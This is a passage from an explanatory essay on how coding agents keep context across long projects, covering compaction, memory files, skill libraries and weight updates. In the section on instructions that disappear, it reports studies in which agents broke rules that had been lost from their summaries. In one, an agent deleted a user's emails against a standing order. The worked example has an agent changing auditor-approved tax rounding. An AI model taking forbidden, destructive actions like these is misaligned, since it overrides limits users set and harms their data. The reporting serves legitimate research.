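| Trigger | Near the window's limit, or when the user asks | At roughly 90% of the window, before a new user message or in the middle of a task |
| Summary | Text written by the Claude model | Encrypted data from an OpenAI server, when the model is OpenAI's |
| What comes back | Project instructions, the agent's saved notes, up to five recently modified files | The session's initial instructions and the user's pending request |
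| User's controls | Threshold, what the summary should focus on, which part of the conversation to summarise | Threshold and summary prompt |

The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's documentation. It also specifies that a file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path. OpenAI doesn't publish Codex's default thresholds, so the 90% figure is an estimate from *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026), a practitioner's guide. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, describes the two points at which Codex compacts.

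According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), Codex passes the encrypted data back to OpenAI with each later request. OpenAI says the data preserves the model's latent understanding of the conversation, but users can't read it to check what the agent still has in its context. Claude Code users, by contrast, can search the summary for a missing instruction.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that Codex, Claude Code and similar agents write each new summary from a context that contains the previous one. A detail omitted from one summary is therefore missing from every later one, unless the agent finds it again on disk.

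A fixed threshold also triggers a summary regardless of what the agent is doing when the window fills. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to choose when to summarize, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts on the fix. The method also keeps the original task description unchanged, which preserves any rules the user gave at the start but not corrections the user made later.

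### Clearing old tool results

Tool output, such as file contents and test logs, takes up much of a coding agent's context window. The harness can delete older outputs and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged, without using a model to paraphrase anything. The version Salle and colleagues tested keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder. The tool's name and the request stay, so the agent can still see that it opened a certain file.

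*CliffCompaction* (2026) compared summaries with methods that discard tool outputs on SWE-bench Verified, using the model Kimi K2.7 and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Without compaction, the agent took about 37 steps per task, 11 of which reread files. Summaries added about 2.4 rereads per task, and discarding tool outputs added 3.8 to 5. *CliffCompaction* argues that those extra rereads are a good sign, because the agent sees an obvious gap and fetches the exact text again, whereas it might trust a summary that left something out.

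This seems right for files, which the agent can reopen at any time, but less convincing for the log of a six-hour experiment. *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* describes a safer variant, in which Claude Code saves bulky results to disk and leaves only their location in the context window. Even with clearing, the harness eventually has to summarise, because the messages themselves keep accumulating.

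Anthropic has reported that clearing tool results improved its agents' performance by 29% on an internal search test, but only the company's own account of the test exists. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, adding this kind of clearing to ordinary summaries made little difference.

### Effects on the quality of the work

Salle and colleagues ran the same harness on three benchmarks that take agents hours: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens but didn't switch compaction off for comparison, though some runs finished without compacting. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from about five times to less than once. Neither model's scores changed much.

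GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with frequent compaction, scoring 0.38 on the paper replications at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error.

Salle and colleagues also saved a full copy of the conversation to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't help any of the models. They attribute this to the benchmarks being "compaction-friendly", meaning that the goal never changes and the agent can recover nearly everything it needs by reading its own work in its files.

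Compaction can also help. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with compaction on one benchmark, at every task length. Weaker agents were more likely to get stuck. Among those that tended to stop early, long repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% of runs. Compaction also multiplied the number of model calls by 1.7 to 3.1.

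So for a task of several hours with a fixed goal, a strong model seems to lose little. The effect over weeks is harder to judge, because the longest runs in Salle and colleagues' tests were limited to ten hours. At GPT-5.4's rate, an agent that worked for 240 hours (six weeks of 40 hours) would compact at least 360 times with the lowest threshold and nearly 50 times with the highest. Their results also come from text summaries in the open-source harness OpenCode, so they may not apply to Codex, where OpenAI's models use the encrypted version.

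### Instructions that disappear

An agent can score well after breaking a rule, so Salle and colleagues checked separately whether the summaries kept the rules. The first message of the program-rebuilding benchmark includes three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Opus 4.6's 0.51.

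The steady rise over a run probably overstates how fast any one model loses the rules. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus 4.6 five times, so the late summaries come mostly from the models that compact often, which also drop the most rules.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work (such as pausing for review between phases) and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out from the code what it has been building, but not which parts it was told to leave alone, such as the login page.

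Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report far heavier losses. They inserted instructions like "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations, and on average only 17% survived summarisation. Most of their summarisers were fairly small models, and many of the conversations were made by joining separate exchanges on similar topics, which may make a stray instruction easier to overlook than in one continuous session. But even the best method kept only 28.6% of 126 instructions from real software issues. Among the inserted instructions, those about how to work were lost most often.

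In Salle and colleagues' data, agents broke rules missing from their summaries about twice as often as rules the summaries had kept, but violations were so rare that the difference could be due to chance. Most of Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain those.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer effect in a test where an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule survived (8%). Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the total from 30 to 13, so having a rule in the context window doesn't guarantee that an agent follows it. The agent was gpt-oss-120b,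 which is much weaker than the models in today's commercial coding agents.

The proposed remedy needs only a small model that reads the user's messages and nothing else, keeps a separate list of standing instructions, and adds the list after each summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions, and a model given the list chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96% of multiple-choice tests. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how harnesses summarise, which developers could fix without a model that learns on the job.

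### Handing over through files

The best-documented way of passing work between sessions comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025. A first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer, sets up the project and writes no more of the product than it has to. Every later session makes some progress and records it. JR Academy, a training company, matches the parts of such a harness to the failures they guard against, and Anthropic's account is similar:

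| Part | What it does | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Setup session | Turns a short request into a list of features and the other files below | Later sessions don't know what the user wants |
| One feature per session | Keeps each session's work small | The agent attempts the whole product and runs out of context halfway |
| Feature list | Records whether each feature works for a user from start to finish | The agent sees some progress and declares the project finished |
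| Progress file and version-control history | Say what earlier sessions did | The agent rereads the code from scratch and guesses how far the work has got |
| Start-up script and basic test | Launch the application and check that it still works | New code hides an existing fault |

Each new session begins with a fixed routine in which the agent checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent commits (saved changes to the code), starts the application and runs the basic test. It then chooses an unfinished feature to work on and commits the code when it finishes. Anthropic's team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format, according to a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. The agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes.

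A progress file can also hold knowledge that compaction tends to destroy. In a guide to using Claude for scientific computing, Anthropic recommends recording failed approaches and why they failed, because otherwise later sessions will try them again. Its example entry records that one numerical method couldn't handle a set of equations and lists its replacement. Such a file would help with long debugging jobs like the one in METR's example.

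Whether a fresh session beats compaction seems to depend on the model. In a later engineering post, Anthropic explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the window and started a new agent from the files. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped splitting the work into single features, and the agent still built a music-editing program in about four hours. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses clearing context as an example of a harness design choice that becomes outdated as models improve.

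All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, mostly from individual builds judged by its own engineers. In one comparison, a single agent made a game editor whose game didn't work, while a more elaborate harness made an editor whose game did work, at over 20 times the cost. The harness added a planner, a separate tester and written agreements about what counted as finished, so the comparison doesn't show what the handoff files contributed. The tester was still useful with Opus 4.6, finding, for example, that a recording button in the music program recorded nothing. An agent that had marked that feature as done would have passed a false record to the next session.

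### A correction on day 2

Suppose an agent is working on the billing system from the earlier example. On day 2 it tidies the code that rounds tax amounts, and the user tells it to undo the change and leave the rounding alone, because the auditors have approved it. The next few days might go like this:

| Time | Correction only in the conversation | Correction also in the project's instruction file |
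|---|---|---|
| Day 2, first compaction | The summary says the user wants the rounding left as it is | The harness reloads the rule from the file |
| Day 3, second compaction | The summary says the tax code is finished and needs no changes | The harness reloads the rule |
| Day 4, third compaction | The summary covers the invoice export and doesn't mention tax | The harness reloads the rule |
| Day 5, a test is off by one cent | The agent changes the rounding | The agent sees the rule and looks elsewhere, or asks |

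Each summary is reasonable on its own. The second turns a prohibition into a statement about progress, and the third drops it because the agent has moved on to other work. If each compaction kept this kind of instruction with 63% probability, as Salle and colleagues' real sessions suggest, the instruction would survive three compactions about 25% of the time, compared with about 82% for an instruction about what to build. This assumes that each loss is independent, which is only a rough guess.

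The choice of file also affects whether an instruction returns after compaction. Claude Code reloads the main project instruction file every time. It doesn't rerun the start-up routine mid-session, so a line in the progress file comes back only if that file is among the five the harness rereads or the agent opens it. A user can also attach a rule to particular files, and compaction removes such a rule until the agent next opens a matching file. That would work well here, since the rule would return when the agent opened the tax code.

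The user or the agent still has to notice that the correction is meant to last and write it down. Claude Code is designed to record corrections, so it may save this one in its own notes. Even then, an agent may read the rule and break it, as the email test showed.

### What a handoff can carry

Files and summaries are best at carrying context, such as the page or so of facts that the billing developer picked up in her first month. Knowing what to include is difficult. *Context Compaction Theory* notes that an agent has to write its summary before it knows what later steps will require. Code and version-control history have less of this problem because they keep details that nobody expected to need.

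Summaries can preserve preferences that are easy to state as rules, such as the lead developer's 300-line limit. The lead's idea of "simple" code is more likely to be reduced to "the lead prefers simple code", which is nearly useless to the next session. The ten code reviews would be a better handoff, but a harness that drops old tool results would probably remove them first, unless the agent had saved them to a file.

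Handoffs mostly don't transfer skill, though they do transfer some of its products. If an agent spends a day working out how to reproduce a fault that appears only under heavy load, and writes a script that does it, the next session can run the script without knowing how the first one worked it out. The car plant's second shift similarly benefited from problems the first shift had already fixed. But the next fault will need a different script, and an agent that has only the old script will be about as good at writing the new one as the first agent was on day 1.

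## Notes, retrieved memories and skill libraries

A handoff file lets the next session continue the work. To do the work better, an agent also has to keep lessons it can reuse, such as which approach to a fault tends to work or how the company's systems behave. The billing developer's discovery that a nightly invoicing job blocks some updates until morning is one such lesson. Developers have built several kinds of external memory for such lessons. All of them leave the model's weights unchanged, but they differ in how they record lessons, select the ones relevant to a new task, load them into the context window and revise them later.

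### A notes file that the agent edits

The simplest design gives the agent a folder and lets it decide what to keep there. Anthropic sells a version of this to developers as its memory tool. As Anthropic described it in late 2025, the tool works like this:

1. Before starting a task, the model looks through the folder and opens the files that seem relevant.
2. While working, it creates files or inserts lines to record what it learns.
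3. It corrects old notes by replacing text, and it can rename or delete whole files.

The developer's own application carries out these changes when the model requests them, so the developer controls where the files are stored and can read them. A standing instruction tells the model to keep the folder up to date and organised, and to create new files only when necessary. An agent working on the billing system might add to its deployment notes that the invoicing job locks the customer records until about 5 a.m.

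All of this depends on the model's judgement, including whether it chooses a file name that will lead a later session to open the file. Anthropic also advises developers to limit file sizes and to consider clearing out files that the agent hasn't opened for a long time. Clearing out old files is a bit risky on a long project, because a note about closing the accounts at year end might go unread for eleven months and then be the most important one in the folder.

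### Automatic extraction and retrieval

Other systems take the writing out of the agent's hands. Mem0, a commercial memory product, is a typical example, and its developers explain the procedure in Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), *Mem0*:

1. After each exchange, a model reads the new messages along with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before them, and extracts facts worth keeping.
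2. Software converts each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten stored memories whose embeddings are most similar.
3. The model compares the new fact with those ten. It adds the fact as a new memory, uses it to extend an old one, deletes an old one that it contradicts, or does nothing.
4. When a question arrives, the software finds the memories closest to it and puts them in the context window.

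Systems of this kind usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the user mentions a month later that the invoicing job now runs only on Sundays. The old memory should be among the ten closest, and the model should delete it and store the new schedule.

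Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, tested it on ten long conversations between pairs of people, with about 200 questions on each. A separate model judged the answers. Mem0 got 66.9% right, and a variant that also stores the links between people, places and events got 68.4%. Putting the whole conversation in the context window got 72.9%. Dedicated memory systems also did worse than full histories in Continual Learning Bench. Parth Asawa, who led that benchmark, suspects that people designed many of these systems without a clear target to optimise, according to Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark.

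Mem0 used only about 1,800 tokens per question, though, compared with 26,000 for the full conversation, and its median response took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.9. The test also favoured the full conversation, because 26,000 tokens is a small fraction of a modern context window. Six weeks of speech would be over a hundred times as long, and at that length an agent may have to rely on retrieval.

### A playbook updated after each task

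Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, propose something between these designs, which they call ACE. The memory is a playbook made of short entries. Each entry has an identifier, a count of how often it helped and how often it misled, and a small piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake. Three roles maintain it, and the same model can play all of them:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context window and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
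2. The reflector reads the record of the attempt, works out what went right or wrong, and extracts lessons.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new or amended entries.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole thing. From time to time, software compares the entries' embeddings and removes duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people often benefit from a concise rule but that models do better with long, detailed instructions from which they can pick what they need, so they try to keep detail. In the billing example, the entry would include the updates that the invoicing job blocks and the error message that appears when it blocks them.

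ACE was tested on AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents complete by writing code to operate simulated everyday applications such as email. The agent worked through the test tasks in sequence and updated its playbook after each one. It never saw the correct answers, only signals such as whether its code ran. The average of DeepSeek-V3.1's four completion rates rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, and to 59.5% when it started with a playbook built from practice tasks.

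Most of the method's gain seems to come from accumulating itemised notes. In a version that learned from practice tasks, the full method gained 17 points. Without the reflector or repeated passes through those tasks, it still gained 12.7 points, about three-quarters as much.

A long playbook raises input costs. On AppWorld, it more than doubled the input per task, from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. But an agent rereads the same playbook at every step, so much of the input can be cached. In a test with GPT-5.1, 92% of input tokens came from a cache, which cut the input bill by 83%.

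### Skill files and ContinualSkillBench

A skill file stores a procedure. The billing agent might write one for releasing a change to the tax code: check that the invoicing job has finished, run the tests, ignore two that often fail for no reason, then release to one customer first. The harness shows the agent a list of available skills, and the agent opens a skill's full text when a task requires it.

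Earlier research cited in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) found that skills written by human experts significantly improve agents' results. Hiring experts to write a skill library for every six-week project would be too expensive, so *ContinualSkillBench* tests whether agents can write their own skills.

The benchmark has five streams of 100 tasks each, in healthcare, law, finance, office work and mathematics. Guan and colleagues began with about 30,000 tasks from existing tests. A language model labelled the skills each task needed and judged whether practice on one task would help with another. The researchers then ordered the tasks from easy to hard, putting tasks that might help with many others earlier. The finance stream, for example, moves from basic calculations through market analysis to strategic decisions. Two people checked all 500 tasks and a sample of 400 of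 the model's judgements, and agreed with 89% of the judgements. Around 70% of eligible tasks need at least one core skill that came up earlier in the stream.

For each task, the agent receives the instructions and its current skills, does the work, and then sees the grader's feedback. It can then create or revise skills for later tasks. Guan and colleagues compared this sequential run with independent runs, in which they wiped the agent's history and skills before every task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the scores here cover only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer in each setting. Experience raised the average from 0.46 to 0.54, with these gains:

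| Stream | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | +0.026 | +0.240 | +0.181 |
| Finance | +0.082 | +0.124 | +0.022 |
| Law | +0.070 | +0.044 | +0.060 |
| Office | +0.120 | +0.007 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics | +0.088 | +0.075 | −0.008 |

Experience helped in 14 of the 15 cases, though often only slightly. Part of the biggest gain came from healthcare questions with one short correct answer, on which GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%. The model probably learned what form of answer the grader accepts, which is still part of learning a job. I doubt it learned that much medicine from a hundred tasks.

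These sequential runs kept the agent's past conversations as well as its skills, so the gains could have come from either. Guan and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition in which the agent kept its history and feedback but couldn't write skills:

| Stream and model | Independent | History only | History and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Law, Opus 4.7 | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
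| Finance, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| Finance, Opus 4.7 | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Healthcare, Opus 4.7 | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

On average, the self-written skills didn't improve performance, but they helped on some kinds of task. On questions with one exact answer, agents with skills did better than agents with only their history in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended work, agents with only their history did better in five of the six. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills make the agent more consistent when a task needs a fixed procedure or format, but may make it rely too much on earlier solutions when it doesn't.

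This is weaker evidence against skill files than it looks, at least for long projects, because both groups of agents still had their history and a skill file mostly repeated what was already in the context window. After several weeks the history won't fit, and the agent needs skills that can replace it. A fairer test for long projects would delete the history and keep only the skills, but Guan and colleagues didn't run one.

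In the same study, GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less. It tended to write a narrow skill for each task instead of merging related ones, so it had a larger library to search, with fewer useful skills in it.

### Do stronger models use memory better?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a persistent notes folder improved the model's play of Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often. A ratio doesn't show how large the gain was, since an improvement from 1% to 4% is three times one from 1% to 2%. The game also suits note-taking, because its rules stay the same and the player soon finds out whether a strategy worked.

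In a post called "Designing loops with Fable 5", Anthropic engineer Lance Martin looked more closely at the notes agents write. BestHub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* summarises his experiment, in which agents answered a series of separate questions about a database, a task from Continual Learning Bench, and could save notes in a shared folder between questions. Martin breaks good note-taking into five steps: record the failure, investigate its cause, check the explanation, turn it into a general rule, and consult the rule later.

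BestHub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*, a summary of the same post, gives examples of how far each model got. Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped after the first step, writing down failures and guesses, such as that a price column might be called "prc" instead of "prc_usd", and rarely looking at them again. Opus 4.7 wrote reference notes on the database and flagged doubtful points for checking, but its verification coverage was only 7 to 33% (median about 17%). Fable 5's coverage reached up to 73% (22 of 30 checks), and it wrote general rules that it reused.

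The 73% is Fable 5's best result, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.7 is 33%, not 17%. Accounts of the post differ on what the 73% measures. The newsletter kenhuangus describes it as the share of planted problems that separate checking agents caught, which would make it a result about checking rather than memory. BestHub's version seems more likely, since it gives the count and fits the database task. Either way, this is one developer's test of its own models on one task.

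Snorkel AI attributes Fable 5's lead on the benchmark to Anthropic training the model to distil general rules and manage its own memory. If that's right, it supports the reply to Patel that training before release can teach a model how to learn after it. Independent results are more mixed. In Guan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gained more from experience on average than Opus 4.7 (0.077 against 0.058), although Opus started from a much higher score, so it had less room to improve. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly weak model, gained only about one point on a financial labelling test when it built its playbook as it went.

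### How written memory fails

An agent can learn the wrong lesson and then apply it for weeks. In the same financial labelling test, agents had to assign terms in company reports to one of 139 categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 70.7% right without a playbook. Building one as it worked raised its score to 76.7% when it saw the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't. Without reliable feedback, it presumably stored some of its mistakes as advice.

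ACE tolerated a few bad lessons surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues had the reflector deliberately insert harmful advice while the agent learned from practice examples:

| Harmful advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 78.3% |
| Every 10th update | 77.0% |
| Every 5th update | 76.1% |
| Every update | 66.7% |
| No playbook at all | 70.7% |

Feedback on long projects often comes late. Moving the billing system's tax calculation might seem to work for three weeks, until the month-end invoices come out wrong. By then the agent may have written a rule recommending the change and applied that rule in several other places.

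A correct lesson can also become outdated. Mem0's deletion step catches this only if somebody mentions the change and the old memory is among the ten closest matches. If a colleague reschedules the invoicing job without mentioning it, Mem0 keeps the old note. ACE's counters don't solve the problem by themselves, because an entry that helped forty times before the change still has a high count afterwards. Dating each note and rechecking old ones before relying on them would help, but would take up some of the time the notes were meant to save. Mem0's graph variant marks an outdated link as invalid instead of deleting it, so an agent can still look up what used to be true, for example to understand why old code looks the way it does.

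A correct, current memory helps only if the software finds it. Embeddings measure whether two texts are about similar things, not whether one matters for the other. For the test that was off by one cent, the memory that matters says that the auditors have approved the tax rounding, but a note about a different test that once failed by a cent is closer in wording and could easily rank higher. Results also depend heavily on the settings. When Chhikara and colleagues retrieved plain chunks of the conversations instead of extracted facts, accuracy ranged from 37% to 61% depending on the size and number of the chunks. Mem0 correctly answered 67% of the questions that needed one fact and 51% of those that combined facts from several sessions, roughly what one would expect if each extra fact were another chance to miss.

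Finally, an agent can destroy its own notes while tidying them. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that has a model rewrite the entire memory after each task. After 60 tasks on AppWorld, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. Unlike compaction, which loses details gradually, this rewrite lost nearly everything at once. ACE avoids the problem by having code merge small changes into the memory. A developer using a plain notes folder could get much of the same protection by keeping old versions of the files.

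### Which kinds of learning notes can replace

Like handoff files, written memory mostly replaces context. The lessons that helped on AppWorld and in Martin's database task were largely facts about how particular systems behave. On AppWorld, the playbook closed about 24% of the gap between the agent's original score and a perfect one. In the three-stream comparison by Guan and colleagues, history and skills together closed about 21%. Treating a success rate as a speed of work is crude, but if notes closed a similar share of the gap for the earlier agent that works at 0.6 of an experienced person's rate, its rate would rise to about 0.7. The person would then need about 12 weeks to overtake the agent instead of 7.5, so the agent would stay ahead through a six-week project but not a six-month one.

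Skill files improved results on tasks with exact answers but not on open-ended work. This suggests that they can add some skill, though probably only where that skill can be written down as a procedure.

One stored sentence is enough for a preference such as a vegetarian diet, an example from Chhikara and colleagues. Agents did better on open-ended work when they kept their full history, which is another reason to save examples of what the lead developer considers "simple" code instead of a rule. If each code review takes 2,000 tokens, all ten take 20,000, and the agent can reload them at the start of every session. A hundred reviews would fill a 200,000-token window, so the agent would have to choose which ones to read.

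## Updating a model's weights after deployment

Knowledge stored in a model's weights takes up no room in the context window, so an agent could train a little after each day's work to keep what it learned. Current agents generally don't do this. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 agent set-ups with leading models from several companies, and all of them kept their weights frozen. The best-known reason for freezing weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages a model's existing abilities.

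### Why new training damages old abilities

Training usually works by gradient descent. The model makes a prediction, a loss measures how wrong it was, and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

W_new = W_old − η × (gradient of the loss at W_old)

where η sets the size of the step. Nothing in this rule refers to earlier lessons.

Training a model on a new question can break its answer to an old one, even in a model with just two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose earlier training taught it to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1) by setting w₁ = w₂ = 1. Training it only on a new question, with inputs (1, 0) and answer 3, raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ doesn't affect that answer. The model now gets the new question right but answers 4 to the old one. Training on both questions together would have found weights of 3 and −1, which get both right. If the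 new question had depended only on a third weight that the old one didn't use, the old answer wouldn't have changed.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in small networks in 1989. In the 1990s researchers tried rehearsing old examples alongside new ones. In 2016 and 2017 they tried penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or adding new weights for each task. Rehearsal works, but the more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse. Transformer reports some evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger language models. It contrasts these models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons while the neocortex changes slowly.

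### Changing only a few weights

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a large store of weights, of which each piece of text uses only a tiny part. The model is small, with 1.3 billion weights in 22 layers. In one middle layer, a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value, replaces the usual block of about 50 million weights. For each token, the model does four parallel look-ups, each finding the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines their values. This is much like attention, except that the keys and values are trained weights and don't come from the text in the context window.

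When new text arrives, the method trains only the slots that this text uses much more than ordinary text does. Each slot i gets a score:

score(i) = (share of the new text's look-ups that went to slot i) × log(1001 / (nᵢ + 1))

where nᵢ is how many of 1,000 batches of general web text also used the slot. Suppose a slot takes 1% of the look-ups but also appears in all 1,000 batches. Its score is 0, because log 1 is 0, and it probably holds something generally useful, such as grammar. A slot that takes 0.1% of the look-ups and appears in only nine batches scores about 0.005. The method trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

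Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each training batch with rephrasings of a single fact. Its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and by 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

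This is a big improvement, but on a task where, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, notes already work well. They hope agents will eventually use this method to get better at skills like coding, but they didn't test that. Their model also had the table from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such tables to existing models and again finds little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's mathematical reasoning.

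### Teaching a model to do without its notes

A model often does a task well with an example in its context window and badly without one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this difference as a training signal. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question along with an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its weights so that its probabilities get closer to the teacher's. The basic loss is

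L = average of log(student's probability of an answer / teacher's probability of it)

taken over answers that the student writes. It is zero when the two agree.

Take the team that switched to a new command for running its tests. Without the user's message, the student gives the new command a probability of 20% and the old one 80%. The teacher has the message in its context window and gives them 90% and 10%. The loss is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36, and it falls to zero as the student comes to give the new command 90% without seeing the message. (Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results from a variant that swaps the student and teacher in the formula.)

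Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on answers it wrote itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce somebody else's wording. They taught it three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool, and medical reasoning. The model kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next one began. Training on its own answers seems to make the model forget less because it changes the model's behaviour less.

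They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, or around two days of listening by the earlier estimate for speech. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| How the model got the information | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
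| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window, no training | 91% | 100% |

The last row somewhat weakens the case for updating weights, because a perfect look-up did slightly better than the best training method. Real look-ups are far from perfect, as the tests of memory systems showed, but for facts the two approaches are close. The case for changing weights is stronger for skills, which are hard to look up.

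Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remained. It also needs a demonstration for each question and depends on how well the model learns from its context. With self-distillation, a 3-billion-weight model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did four and seven points better, respectively. Larger models should therefore benefit more, but a model that misreads a manual in its context window would presumably be trained on its own misreading.

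### Models that write their own training material

Training directly on the disaster articles hardly worked. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, found the same with short passages, and so trained a model to rewrite the text first. Their method, called SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A LoRA adapter trains on the passage and the list.
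3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens the kind of list that led to the best answers.

A 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this procedure and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding lists it wrote without step 4 to the training raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of step 4, it reached 47.0%, about the same as with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model (46.3%).

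When Zweiger and colleagues made many such updates one after another, the model still gradually lost accuracy on the earlier passages. The method is also slow to set up, although a developer would only do this once, before release. Judging one list means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages with five lists each come to 500 lists, or four to six hours if run one at a time. A harder problem is that step 4 needs questions with known answers about each passage, and companies don't usually have these for material such as a description of their billing system. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too.

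### Learning while reading

These methods all learn from text in a separate step after it has arrived. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trains on its context as it reads. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model takes one step of the gradient rule given earlier, with a loss that measures how badly it predicted those tokens. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers change. A second set of weights alongside them stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so older text can affect the output only through the changed weights.

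Updating an ordinary model in this way helps little. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during the original training, so that the starting weights improve quickly when updated. This is much like what the optimists in the pre-baking dispute suggested, that a model could be trained before release to learn well afterward.

With a 3-billion-weight model and 128,000 tokens of text, the method predicted the next token slightly better than full attention and read the text 2.7 times as fast. Its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, so it avoids the main problem with the KV cache. But it loses details: it retrieved a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention. An agent built like this might learn how the billing code generally works but forget the name of the setting that makes it build. That would be tolerable if the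 agent could open the file and check.

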